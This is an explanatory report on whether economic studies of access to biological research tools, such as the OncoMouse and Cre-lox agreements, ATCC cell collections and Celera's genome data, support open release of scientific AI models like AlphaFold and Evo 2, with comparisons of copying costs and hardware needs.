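# How far evidence on biological research tools transfers to access policy for AI models

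## Research tools, AI models and the argument from one to the other

A research tool is a material, data set, method or model that scientists use to make further discoveries. Biologists use thousands of them, including strains of laboratory animals, collections of living cells, databases of genes and, more recently, AI models trained on biological data. Whoever controls a tool sets its access terms, which cover its price, its licence, who may use it and how it reaches them. Those terms can affect follow-on research, the later work that uses or builds on the tool, which economists usually measure by counting citations, patents or products. Studies of several biological tools found that easier access increased both the amount and the variety of follow-on research. Advocates of open release can cite those findings when the tool is an AI model, but the findings apply only to the extent that the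 model resembles the tools studied in the ways that produced those effects.

The OncoMouse is a well-known biological research tool. Researchers at Harvard gave this mouse a cancer-causing gene so that it readily develops tumours. Laboratories can use it to watch a cancer begin or to test treatments. In 1988 it became the basis of the first US patent on a higher organism. According to *Managing Innovation*, an article on the mouse and its patents, later patents claimed essentially any non-human mammal with any inserted cancer-causing gene, so a university that engineered its own cancer-prone mouse would probably infringe them. The chemical company DuPont, whose contribution to the discovery was a $6 million donation, held the exclusive licence.

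DuPont required researchers to obtain a costly licence and report back every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's biomedical research agency, signed two agreements with DuPont, one covering the OncoMouse and the other covering Cre-lox, a technique for making mice whose genes change only under chosen conditions. After that, academic researchers filled in a one-page form and paid a small fee for the cost of the mouse. The agreements also removed reach-through claims, which Bubela, Guebert and Mishra (2015), in *Use and Misuse of Material Transfer Agreements*, describe as an owner's claims on whatever a user develops with the material.

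AlphaFold, a series of AI models from Google DeepMind, is a newer kind of research tool. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which strongly affects what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of molecules in the chain. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, including potential drugs.

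AlphaFold is a biological AI tool, meaning a model trained on biological data that makes predictions or designs in biology. Some of these tools are broad enough to count as scientific foundation models, which are large models trained on wide-ranging scientific data and adaptable to many research tasks. One example is Evo 2, which was trained on genomes from all domains of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that the model predicts the effects of mutations without extra training for that task and generates new DNA sequences at the scale of whole genomes.

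### What the owner of a model can share or keep back

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and non-rival if it does not. A single mouse is rival because only one laboratory can have it at a time, but the knowledge of how to engineer it is non-rival because any number of laboratories can use it at once. In *Of Mice and Academics*, an economic study of the NIH agreements, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) start from the non-rivalry of ideas and add that nobody can foresee all the ways others will use an idea.

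Separately, a good is excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it. DuPont could exclude researchers from a non-rival technique because patent law allowed it to. The owner of an AI model hardly needs the law, since it can keep the file on its own computers. That file is also non-rival. In *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) compares models with books and television shows, in that the first copy takes vast resources and later copies cost much less.

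The owner mainly guards the weights, the learned numbers that, together with the code, make up a trained model. Someone who has both can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. A laboratory might fine-tune a protein model on its own measurements. With access through an API (application programming interface, the set of rules by which one program talks to another), the model stays on its provider's computers, and the user sends requests and receives outputs. Some providers also offer fine-tuning through an API. But a provider can change or close an API at any time, and nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded.

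Sharing a model is therefore a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposed a scale of six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar scale with seven. Both mainly grade what a user receives. For scientific models, who qualifies as a user also matters a good deal, and a scale that accounts for this has six kinds of access terms.

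The tightest form of access is internal use only. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company spun off from Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE, a system that its own drug design teams use every day. The company has made versions for work with its pharmaceutical partners, but it does not plan to reveal how the system works, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

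The next form of access is an API for vetted users, which is how OpenAI offers its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind. Eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply since September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* lists the criteria: legitimate research with a clear public benefit, strong governance and safety oversight, and secure, controlled access. This arrangement is close to what biosecurity specialists call managed access, in which riskier tools require stricter checks on users.

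An API open to everyone does away with vetting but usually keeps some conditions. AlphaGenome, which predicts how stretches of DNA regulate genes, has a free API for non-commercial use. Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome* recommends it for small and medium-sized analyses that need thousands of predictions, and warns that the query rate varies with demand. Although the weights may be non-rival, API users compete for time on the provider's computers.

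A developer can also release weights on request, and the standard case is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. Anyone may download the code, but according to the *AlphaFold 3* code page, the company grants access to the weights at its "sole discretion" and aims to answer requests within two or three business days. Its request form limits access to non-commercial organisations such as universities and government bodies. Recipients may not share the weights outside their organisation or use the model's output to train a similar model, and each file has a unique identifier that links it to the person who requested it.

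A model has open weights if anyone may download its weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 this way, without the training code. Full release, the most open option, includes code, data and weights. Evo 2's developers chose full release, as did the OpenFold Consortium, which rebuilt AlphaFold 3 as an open model called OpenFold3 and published everything needed to retrain it.

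Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Unbundling AI Openness* that a single line from closed to open is a simplification. A developer can release or withhold the data, weights, code and documentation separately, and can attach different conditions to each. With AlphaFold 3, for example, the code has a permissive licence, the weights require an application, and a free web server gives non-commercial users a somewhat limited version. The line is still useful for asking which access terms an argument supports.

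### The argument in five premises

Put in full, the inference from biological tools to AI models looks like this:

1. Restrictive access terms kept researchers from using biological tools.
2. Loosening those terms raised the amount and the variety of follow-on research.
3. The supply of new tools did not fall.
4. Wider access caused no harm large enough to offset the gain.
5. AI models resemble those tools in each of these respects.

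Conclusion: scientific AI models should be released openly, that is, with open weights at least.

Premise 1 reflects a worry that biologists had at the time. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described growing concern that licensing restrictions and logistical problems might keep engineered mice from some researchers who needed them. The premise covers only the licensing restrictions.

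The main evidence for premises 2 and 3 comes from the mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the 2009 study, used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. After the NIH agreements, new researchers began using the affected mice and explored more varied lines of work, and scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice. The finding about new mice matters because the usual defence of patents predicts the opposite. If inventors earn less from a tool, they have less reason to make the next one, so a burst of research on existing tools could be followed by fewer new tools.

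Premise 4 concerns dual-use tools, which are useful for legitimate research and also for causing serious harm. For example, knowledge that helps someone design a vaccine could also help someone make a weapon. The relevant harm is only what release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other technologies. The premise also requires comparing that harm with the benefits, and citation counts don't measure harm.

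Premise 5 claims that restrictive terms keep researchers from using AI models, that looser terms would increase and diversify research with them, that developers would go on building them, and that the added harm would stay small. Some of these four claims might hold for a given model while others don't. For instance, a company might release a harmless and very useful model and then decline to pay for a successor.

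The word "open" can also mislead. Murray and colleagues define openness broadly, as "any event or device that increases a researcher's ability to access" other researchers' ideas or materials. By that definition, a cheaper API or a shorter application form counts as openness. In AI policy, "open" usually means that anyone can download a model's weights. Evidence that openness in the broad sense helped research supports loosening access terms, but a case for open weights in particular needs further argument.

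One argument for open weights does not rely on the mouse studies. NTIA argues that open weights let universities and non-profits, which cannot afford to train large models, contribute to AI research and make it more diverse. It adds that the net benefit may be limited where researchers lack computing power or training data. These claims are mostly forecasts, so the biological studies are appealing because they measured what researchers did after access terms changed.

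### When a finding carries over

A causal finding describes what one change did in one setting. Suppose a city makes its buses free, passenger numbers rise by a third, and a nearby town expects the same result if it does the same. If people in the town avoid the bus because it comes every two hours, free fares won't solve that problem. The city's new passengers may have been students, and the town may have no college. The town may already have a free tram along the same street. Or the town may want fewer cars on the road, whereas the city counted passengers. Any of these differences could make the city's result a poor guide for the town, though many other differences, such as the colour of the buses, are irrelevant.

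A finding about mice holds for AI models only if the two cases are similar enough in four ways: the barrier removed, the users affected, their alternatives and the outcome measured.

For the mice, the barrier was a set of legal and financial terms. The agreements changed those terms and, as Murray and colleagues note, also made the animals available through the Jackson Laboratory, the world's largest non-profit repository of research mice. Some restrictions remained. The notice of NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* refers to research that NIH conducts or supports, and says that DuPont could still draw value from commercial applications. A free licence for academics, obtained with a short form, is closer to the terms for AlphaFold 3's weights than to open weights. For an AI model, the barrier might be the price, a ban on commercial use, the inability to fine-tune or a shortage of computers, and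 each kind of release removes only some of these.

The users were academics, and in Murray and colleagues' theory, cheap access widens research because academics can choose their own direction and follow odd ideas. A company can order its scientists to stay with the practical plan. The people waiting for a scientific AI model include academics, drug companies and software start-ups, and the theory predicts that the academics will behave differently from the companies.

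How much a restriction on a tool hinders researchers depends on whether they have a substitute, meaning another tool that does nearly the same job and is available on other terms. The better the substitute, the less difference a change in the original tool's terms will make. The OncoMouse patents were so broad that a laboratory could hardly engineer a lawful substitute of its own. A company that may not use AlphaFold 3, however, can turn to OpenFold3, which is open to commercial users, as Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported.

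The mouse study counted the papers that cited each mouse and checked whether their authors and institutions were new to that mouse, and whether they had keywords that no earlier paper on it had used. These are reasonable measures of how much research took place and how varied it was. A government deciding on a model's release may care more about new medicines or the chance of a deliberate outbreak, and a rise in citations is weak evidence about the first and no evidence about the second.

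## What the studies of biological tools measured

By the 1990s, biologists had three main methods for engineering mice, each covered by a broad patent. The University of Utah held the patent on knock-out mice, in which researchers delete a chosen gene, but never enforced it, and laboratories could buy the animals for roughly what it cost to supply them. DuPont controlled the patents on Onco and Cre-lox mice and enforced both. The NIH agreements loosened DuPont's terms in 1998 and 1999 but changed nothing for knock-out mice, so Murray and colleagues could use knock-out mice as a comparison group.

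### DuPont's terms before the agreements

DuPont's licence charged a fee, required annual reports and limited informal swaps of mice between academic laboratories. It also made reach-through claims on revenue from any commercial product that came out of the work. Very few universities or researchers signed. The others could ask a colleague for mice, but the colleague often wanted co-authorship in return, and universities usually prohibited the exchange because DuPont might sue. They could also engineer their own mice, which took at least 18 months and might still infringe DuPont's patents.

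Onco mice were easier to get than Cre-lox mice. In 1992 Ken Paigen, then director of the Jackson Laboratory, announced that the laboratory would distribute Onco mice without a licence, openly defying DuPont's patent rights. Scientists could therefore get Onco mice but risked a lawsuit by using them, especially for applied work. No open repository supplied Cre-lox mice until 1998. The Onco agreement mainly removed a legal risk, while the Cre-lox agreement also created a supply of animals.

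Neither agreement cancelled a patent. In the 2016 lecture slides *Économie de la science*, Aghion dates the Cre-lox agreement to 1 July 1998 and says both agreements covered internal research at non-profit institutions. The journalist Russo reported in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* that a separate agreement let the Jackson Laboratory supply Cre-lox animals to companies too.

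### What happened to research on the mice

Scientists who engineer a new mouse publish a paper describing it, and scientists who later use it normally cite that paper. Murray and colleagues collected 2,171 papers that described new mice and were published between 1987 and 1998, then followed their citations through 2006. The agreements did not affect the mice in most of these papers, of which 1,895 described knock-out mice and 146 described mice with natural mutations. The results depend on the other 6% of the sample, which consists of 28 papers on Cre-lox mice and 102 on Onco mice.

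The difference-in-differences estimate came from a model of roughly this form:

ln(expected citations to paper j in year t) = γⱼ + βₜ + δₐ + ψ × Postⱼₜ

γⱼ accounts for how popular each paper is, βₜ for anything that affects all papers in year t, and δₐ for the usual rise and fall in citations as a paper reaches age a. Post equals 1 for a Cre-lox or Onco paper once its agreement has had time to influence publications, and 0 otherwise. A separate term covers the year of signing and the year after. ψ is then the change specific to the affected mice. In the 2009 working paper, Murray and colleagues estimated ψ at 0.264. Since e to the power 0.264 is about 1.30, papers on the affected mice received about 30% more citations a year than they would have without the agreements.

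The increase was 22% in the three years after the initial two-year period and 43% after that. If scientists had only been catching up on postponed experiments, the effect should have faded. Citations from leading journals rose by 41%, so the extra work was not mainly minor papers in obscure journals.

Much of the growth came from authors and subjects that were new to a given mouse. In the table, "new" means that the author or subject had not appeared in citations to that mouse's paper in any earlier year. The authors in the table are senior authors, whose names come last on a biology paper.

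| What Murray and colleagues counted | Change among new ones | Change among earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
| Institutions | +27% | +13% (borderline) |
| Keywords | +26% | −7.5% (not significant) |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |

The keyword result is the best evidence that research became more varied, because newcomers could have repeated what others had done. As a paper ages, its users normally settle into a few lines of work and introduce fewer new keywords. A chart from the American Economic Association, covering mice first described in 1992–94, shows this decline continuing for knock-out mice, while new keywords picked up again for Cre-lox and Onco mice after the agreements.

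The two agreements also had different effects, in line with the different barriers they removed. Citations rose by 47% for Cre-lox mice and 27% for Onco mice. Cre-lox citations more than doubled in basic-research journals but did not change in applied journals. Onco citations rose by 57% in applied journals, with no significant change in basic-research journals. Basic researchers could already get Onco mice from the Jackson Laboratory, so the agreement mattered most to applied scientists, who had more reason to fear legal action from DuPont and its claims on revenue.

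The size of the difference is uncertain, though, because so few mice were affected. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 17% to 84% for Cre-lox and 13% to 42% for Onco. Because those ranges overlap, the evidence for an increase with each type of mouse is much stronger than the evidence that the increase was larger for Cre-lox.

Murray and colleagues found no significant sign that interest in Cre-lox and Onco mice was already growing faster than interest in knock-out mice before the agreements, although their year-by-year estimates were imprecise. To allow for such a difference, they also ran a version of the model that gave the affected mice their own trend. According to Aghion's slides, citations in that version were about 15% higher at first, a weakly significant difference, and the gap then grew by about 5% a year. The evidence is therefore stronger for a gradual rise than for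 an immediate jump.

The main estimates seem to have changed little in the article Murray and colleagues published in 2016. Aghion was still presenting the 2009 coefficients that November, months after the article came out, though a note on one slide gives the overall rise as about 20%.

These figures describe academic publishing, since 97.5% of the citing papers had at least one author at a public institution. Companies used the mice too, but they tended to patent their results instead of publishing them. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion 2010) charts patents that mention Cre-lox mice and shows no apparent change in company patenting after the 1998 agreement. The agreement was meant for academics, so this result is unsurprising, and the study provides no evidence of how companies respond to free access.

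The figures also don't measure the total amount of research. Murray and colleagues think scientists put off by DuPont's licence had been working on other projects. Some of the extra papers on Cre-lox and Onco mice may therefore have replaced papers on something else. If a scientist switched from a knock-out mouse to a Cre-lox mouse, the switch would count twice, raising citations in the affected group and lowering them in the comparison group.

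### Cell collections that no patent covered

*Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2010) used the second natural experiment, which did not involve patents. It studied biological resource centers, which collect, test, store and distribute living materials such as cell lines and microbes. The largest, the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Virginia, holds more than a million materials.

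Without a center like ATCC, scientists usually get cells from one another. A laboratory that has published a discovery may be slow to help a rival, and it may no longer have the right cells or may never have had them. In the 1970s, researchers found that HeLa, an especially vigorous line of human cancer cells, had contaminated dozens of other widely used lines, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. ATCC checks the identity of the cells it receives, keeps them alive for decades and supplies them to all scientists on the same terms.

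Researchers tend to deposit their most important materials, so the papers behind those materials would probably attract many citations anyway. Furman and Stern therefore studied three collections that moved to ATCC for reasons unrelated to their importance. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering each gave one up in the early 1980s because of funding pressure, and the third moved in 1994 when Adi Gazdar, the scientist in charge of it, left the National Cancer Institute. Furman and Stern matched each of the 108 papers linked to these collections with a similar paper, from the same journal and year where possible, whose materials had not moved.

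After the transfer, citations to the 108 papers rose by between 57% and 135%, depending on the statistical model. The estimate was 125% with a separate baseline for every paper, but fell to 68% when Furman and Stern also allowed the deposited papers to follow their own trend over time. The effect grew gradually from about 40% soon after deposit to more than 125% ten years later.

Even apart from the effect of the transfer, the 108 papers received about twice as many citations as their matches because they described more important work, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The same problem arises with AI models, because an open model's quality may explain both its popularity and its developer's decision to release it.

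As with the mice, use spread to new places, with the number of institutions citing a paper for the first time rising by 98%. Citations from papers that spanned several subjects rose by more than 150%, while citations from single-subject papers fell slightly. The rise was also larger for papers from less prestigious journals (116%) than for papers from leading ones (70%), according to MIT News' *How research goes viral*. Furman and Stern's explanation is that a top journal already gives readers some confidence in a result, so ATCC's testing adds less.

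The rise in citations may only show that the transfers changed what scientists cited, not what they did. ATCC's catalogue lists a paper for each material, and users might have started citing that paper in place of another by the same team. Furman and Stern therefore checked citations to the team's most closely related paper for each material. Those rose too, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule out a shift away from other laboratories' materials.

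This study is useful for the argument about AI because the law did not change. The three collections already offered their materials to other scientists without patents or formal transfer contracts. The move to ATCC added testing, dependable supply, long-term storage and a well-known catalogue. Those services were enough to produce an effect at least as large as that of the mouse agreements, though the two studies cover different tools and decades and their estimates are too rough to compare closely. The study concerned materials from tumour collections, so it is no guide to sharing dangerous germs.

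Furman and Stern also estimated whether deposits are good value. They put the cost of adding a material to a center at $10,000, the top of the range in an international survey. A typical paper from a top-ten biology department receives 24.6 citations in its first five years, so a 68% increase adds 16.7 citations, at about $600 each. Funding new research at such a department costs about $2,900 per citation. Across their examples, new research cost from three to more than ten times as much per citation as deposits.

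The calculation treats all citations as equally valuable, whether they come from a paper on a new cancer treatment or one that nobody reads, and whether they cite an old discovery or a new one. Furman and Stern call the exercise speculative. It supports the claim that deposits are a cheap way to increase use more strongly than the claim that governments should move money from research to storage.

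### Gene sequences under contract

Gene sequences are a closer match for AI models than mice or cells, because one person's use of a sequence, like use of a model, doesn't leave less of it for others. In 1998 a new private company, Celera, set out to sequence the human genome within three years, in competition with the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The public project required its laboratories to post sequences online within 24 hours for anyone to use. Celera published an incomplete draft genome in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. By 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in that draft.

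For up to two years, some genes were available only on Celera's terms while others were already in the public domain. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) used this period to measure the effect of those terms. Celera had at some point controlled 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes.

Anyone who agreed not to redistribute or commercialise Celera's genome data could view it on the company's website or order it on a free DVD. Academics could use the data in non-commercial research and publish the results. Commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Because users could not pass the data on, Celera could also sell access to large institutions. Drug companies were reportedly paying $5 million to $15 million a year, and universities and non-profits $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. They paid even though everyone knew that the public project would soon release the same sequences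 for free.

Celera's terms for academics were similar to those Google DeepMind attaches to AlphaFold 3's weights. Celera also sold licences to companies, which Google DeepMind does not do for the weights.

Williams measured how many papers linked each gene to a disease or other trait, how well scientists understood those links and whether anyone offered a diagnostic test based on the gene. By 2009, the average Celera gene had 1.2 such papers, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera genes had a test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Taken at face value, the gaps amount to about 1,400 missing papers and 40 missing tests.

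But the public project had targeted genes with known medical importance first, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were probably less promising to begin with. Williams addressed this in three ways, the first of which was to adjust for the number of papers published on each gene in each year from 1970 to 2000, before the draft genome came out. The gap narrowed, but Celera's genes still had 20% to 30% less follow-on research and product development.

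Second, she compared each Celera gene with itself, before and after the public project sequenced it again. While a gene was under Celera's terms, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers on it per year, a reduction of roughly 45% relative to the average gene. Publications rose in the first year after release and stayed at the higher level. There was no burst of papers, as there would have been if scientists had done the research earlier and held back the results until the terms expired.

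Third, she looked only at Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into. The two groups soon had similar numbers of papers per year, but through the end of the data, the genes released in 2003 were less likely to have a known link to a trait. Her results are consistent with scientists having lost a year of progress to the extra year under Celera's terms and never having made it up.

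The timing of licence negotiations may explain why the terms had such an effect. Suppose a drug company wants to develop a test based on a Celera gene. If the two companies agree on a licence before the work begins, the drug company can still walk away, so Celera has a reason to leave it a share of the profit. If they negotiate after the drug company has spent its money, Celera can demand more, and a company that expects this may never start. Williams concluded from Celera's contracts and conversations with researchers that negotiations often came this late.

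This explains the missing tests better than the missing papers, because academics could use the data without paying. Free access for non-commercial users did not remove the gap, perhaps because some academics hoped to commercialise their work or found that the ban on redistribution made it hard to collaborate and build shared databases.

The Celera study has advantages over the other two because its affected group is larger and it covers diagnostic tests, which doctors can use, whereas citations only record scientists' use of one another's work. Still, a test may not help patients, and Williams did not measure health. Nor did she conclude that science would have been better off without Celera, whose arrival may have sped up the public project. She took the existence of the sequences as given and considered only the terms on which others could use them.

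### Patents that had little effect

Celera also applied for patents on many of its genes, but most of the applications failed. Other organisations did obtain patents, which by the 2000s covered a substantial part of the human genome. If intellectual property in general slowed research, work on those genes should have slowed as it did on Celera's.

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found by two methods that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or product development. The first method compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. The second used the fact that some patent examiners approve applications more readily than others, so whether a gene is patented depends partly on luck.

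The two sets of results concern the same kind of tool and similar outcomes, so the form of the restriction may explain much of the difference. Celera's users had to accept its conditions before they saw a sequence. A patent is a public document that discloses the gene, and a laboratory can study that gene without contacting the owner or even knowing about the patent. The patent affects the laboratory's work only if the owner objects or the laboratory expects an objection.

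Surveys of scientists support this explanation. In *View from the Bench*, Walsh, Cho and Cohen (2005) asked academic biomedical researchers in the United States about obstacles to their work. None had abandoned a project because of someone else's patent, and only about 1% reported a delay. Access to materials was a much bigger problem, because a laboratory can ignore a patent but can't run an experiment on cells it doesn't have. About a fifth said that another party had turned down their most recent request for a material. Furman and Stern cite this survey when they discuss why scientists may refuse such requests, for instance because the requester could use the material to undermine the original result.

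Surveys have their own weakness, since people may not remember projects they never seriously considered. A scientist who avoided Cre-lox mice from the start might not think DuPont's patent had stopped anything. But Sampat and Williams did not rely on anyone's memory, and they also found little effect.

### Practical barriers and rights on paper

The studies suggest that research increases when someone removes a barrier that scientists actually face. For Cre-lox mice, the barrier was an enforced licence and the lack of an open supplier. For the cell lines, it was unreliable supply and doubt about what the samples contained. For Celera's genes, it was a contract that every user had to accept. Where a right existed mostly on paper, as with Utah's knock-out patent and the average gene patent, research went ahead much as it would have without the right.

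Citations rose by 27% after the agreement on Onco mice, even though the Jackson Laboratory was already distributing the mice and scientists were using them without a licence. Unlike Utah, DuPont had made clear that it wanted its patent terms followed, and universities worried about a lawsuit. A legal threat can be a practical barrier if people believe it, even when they can get the tool. The effect was concentrated in applied research, which fits this account because applied researchers had the most to lose.

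This pattern comes from comparing a handful of cases, and none of the economists set out to test it. The tools differ in many ways besides their barriers to access, and the outcomes measured range from citations to diagnostic tests. Some of the affected groups are small enough that a few unusual papers could move the estimates. The comparison between Celera's contracts and gene patents is the most informative, because the tool is nearly the same but the type of restriction differs.

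The pattern means that the wording of a licence is not enough to assess premise 1, the claim that restrictive terms kept researchers from using the tools. An AI model's licence may forbid commercial use even though anyone can download the weights. That ban may stop a drug company with cautious lawyers but make no difference to a graduate student. If the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, neither of them can fine-tune the model without the developer's help, whatever the licence allows.

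## Copying a mouse and copying a model

Anyone with a breeding pair of OncoMice can produce more, so calling mice rival and models non-rival is too simple. The two differ in how much time, money and skill it takes to make another working copy, and in how reliably the copy matches the original.

### The price of one more copy

NIH funds four public mouse repositories that form the Mutant Mouse Resource and Research Center (MMRRC) consortium. On an undated price list, MMRRC charges non-profit institutions $290 for a live mouse. If a strain exists only as frozen sperm or embryos, a litter costs $2,016 to $5,649 and may include just one mouse with the mutation. Fees now vary by strain, according to MMRRC's *Ordering & Pricing*, and the buyer usually pays the courier.

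Most frozen strains take 12 to 15 weeks to recover, according to The Jackson Laboratory's *Efficient Mouse Colony Management*. The laboratory that receives the mice must then house, feed and test them. A colony that needs frequent genetic testing costs from a few thousand dollars to more than $10,000 a year, though this estimate comes from a supplier that sells freezing as the cheaper alternative.

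Plasmids are much easier to copy than mice. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that bacteria duplicate as they grow, and biologists use plasmids to carry genes into cells. Addgene, a non-profit repository, charges academics $89 plus shipping for one. Buyers can put the plasmid into bacteria, grow them overnight and extract far more DNA than they bought. Further copies cost little except labour.

At that price, a physical tool can spread quickly. The first papers on editing genomes with CRISPR, a method for changing chosen stretches of DNA, appeared in January 2013. Within 18 months, Addgene had sent out more than 23,000 CRISPR plasmids (Kamens, 2014, *Addgene*). The low price explains only part of this spread, because CRISPR was also easier to use than earlier methods, one of which could require a kit of 834 plasmids.

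Repository fees are an imperfect measure of copying costs. MMRRC's fees help pay for genetic checks, health monitoring and customer support, while NIH grants pay to bring in and archive most strains. Companies pay $590 for the same mouse that universities get for $290, so at least part of the commercial price depends on who is buying.

Files cost far less to copy. The human genome's roughly 3 billion letters take up about 3 gigabytes (GB) as plain text, so Celera could fit its data on a DVD. A model's weights file commonly takes up about two bytes per weight. One widely used version of ESM-2, a family of protein models that Meta released openly, has 650 million weights and takes up about 1.3 GB. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and takes up about 80 GB.

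The table assumes that sending data costs $0.09 per GB, a typical list price for commercial cloud storage, and that the user's connection runs at 100 megabits per second.

| Tool | Cost of one more copy | Time to copy | Loss of quality | Need for a trusted supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse strain | $290 for a live mouse; $2,016–$5,649 for a litter from frozen stock; shipping extra | 12–15 weeks from frozen stock | Colonies change genetically and can mix with other strains | High |
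| Plasmid | $89, plus shipping; very little for later copies | Overnight growth, plus delivery for the first copy | Mutations and mix-ups | High for the first copy |
| Sequence database (one human genome) | About $0.27 | About 4 minutes | None, if the user checks the file | Low for the copy; higher for corrections and updates |
| File of weights | About $0.12 for ESM-2; $7.20 for Evo 2 | About 2 minutes for ESM-2; under 2 hours for Evo 2 | None, if the user checks the file | Low for the copy; higher for evidence that the model works |

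Large public sequence databases are thousands of times bigger than one genome, so copying an entire database can take days and cost more than copying a model. Most users need only a small part, which they can look up online.

### Whether the copy matches the original

Two mouse colonies with the same ancestors slowly become different strains. C57BL/6J and C57BL/6NJ, two common laboratory mice, have bred separately since 1951, and each has picked up its own mutations. *Genetic quality* (Yoshiki, Ballard and Perez, 2022) describes a liver study that went wrong for this reason. The researchers removed a gene from C57BL/6NJ mice. Losing the gene seemed to worsen liver damage when they compared these animals with ordinary C57BL/6J mice, but the correct comparison, with ordinary C57BL/6NJ mice, showed that the loss protected the liver.

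Record-keeping also causes problems. RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, tested more than 200 strains that laboratories had submitted in 2019 and found that 21% had incorrect information about the genetic change and 6% were contaminated with other genetic material.

Plasmids have similar problems. Shepard's *A Look at Addgene's QC Process* reports that Addgene's staff find errors in 30% of the plasmids that laboratories deposit, although the errors often do not affect how the plasmid works. VectorBuilder's *High Prevalence of Errors Found in Lab-Made Plasmids Globally* (2024) reports errors in nearly half of more than 2,500 plasmids. VectorBuilder sells plasmids, so it benefits if scientists distrust the ones they make themselves. All these rates measure how often a tool differs from its description, whether because of a design mistake, a bad label or faulty copying.

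A model file can be copied without errors. A developer can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and a user who gets the same code from a download can be confident that nothing has changed. But a perfect copy of a model can still come with a misleading description. A checksum doesn't show whether the developer trained the model on the listed data or whether its predictions are accurate. Some formats for weights can also hide harmful code, so it matters where a file came from.

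### How cheap copying affects the case for openness

One argument for openness is stronger when copying is cheap. Suppose a mouse costs $290 to supply and a scientist would get only $100 of value from it. Turning that scientist away saves $290 and loses $100 of value. If the tool is instead a model that costs $7.20 to send, turning the scientist away still loses $100 of value but saves only $7.20. A restriction on copying a model therefore keeps people out while saving almost no resources that someone else could use.

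The argument applies to a model that already exists. It doesn't address whether the owner needs the income to build another, or whether some users would cause harm. It also applies more to weights than to APIs, where a price or a limit on requests can reflect the provider's computing costs.

Easy copying also removes one reason scientists refuse to share. *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research* (Cohen and Walsh, 2008) reports that one in nine academic biomedical researchers had to abandon a project each year because someone did not supply materials or information. Laboratories were less likely to comply if they received many requests or had more competitors. Putting a model online removes the workload, since a thousand downloads take little more of the developer's time than ten, but a developer who fears competitors still has the same reason to refuse.

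However, easy copying also makes some of the evidence from biology less relevant. Before a repository takes over a material, the laboratory that made it has to find staff time for requests, fill in customs forms and arrange legal agreements. After a student leaves, the laboratory may not be able to find the right tube in the freezer. For a downloadable file, the legal agreement is almost the only one of these problems that remains.

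Furman and Stern measured a rise in citations after cell collections moved to ATCC. That rise is a poor forecast for a model whose weights are already online, because better testing, storage and supply add little to a file that anyone can already copy exactly.

The mouse agreements offer closer comparisons. Lifting a ban on commercial use of weights that are already public would resemble the Onco agreement, which mainly removed a legal risk. Releasing weights that a company had kept private would be more like the Cre-lox agreement, which also made the mice easier to get. Even then, the mouse result includes the benefit of having a professional repository breed and check the animals.

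Models still need some of the services that repositories provide. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) calls for hosting platforms to help users find models, compare them and keep them working. A model can stop running when the software around it changes, even though its weights are intact. Users also need fair tests of accuracy, much as cell biologists needed ATCC to confirm what was in a vial. None of the economic studies measured how much these services would increase research with AI models.

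### The resources a model needs

A free copy of a model is useful only to people who can run it and use the results. That takes computers, engineers and often a laboratory, all of which are rival. An engineer who spends a week installing Evo 2 for one research group can't spend that week helping another.

Hardware costs depend heavily on the model's size. AI models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and the weights have to fit in the chips' memory. The 1.3 GB version of ESM-2 fits easily on a gaming computer, which many biologists or their students already have. It can also run on a laptop without a GPU, though more slowly.

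Evo 2's largest version needs specialised equipment. An H100, a GPU that Nvidia makes for data centres, typically has 80 GB of memory. The model's weights alone would fill that memory and leave no room for the calculations, so a laboratory needs at least two. In 2024 NTIA used $20,000 as a modest estimate of the price of an H100. At that price, two would cost $40,000, not including the server, electricity and cooling.

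Renting is cheaper for occasional use. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a 100-hour project on two of them costs $600. The laboratory would have to rent both for about 6,700 hours, or nine months without a break, to spend $40,000. For many groups, the larger obstacle is finding someone who can set up the software, split the model across two chips and recognise when the output is wrong.

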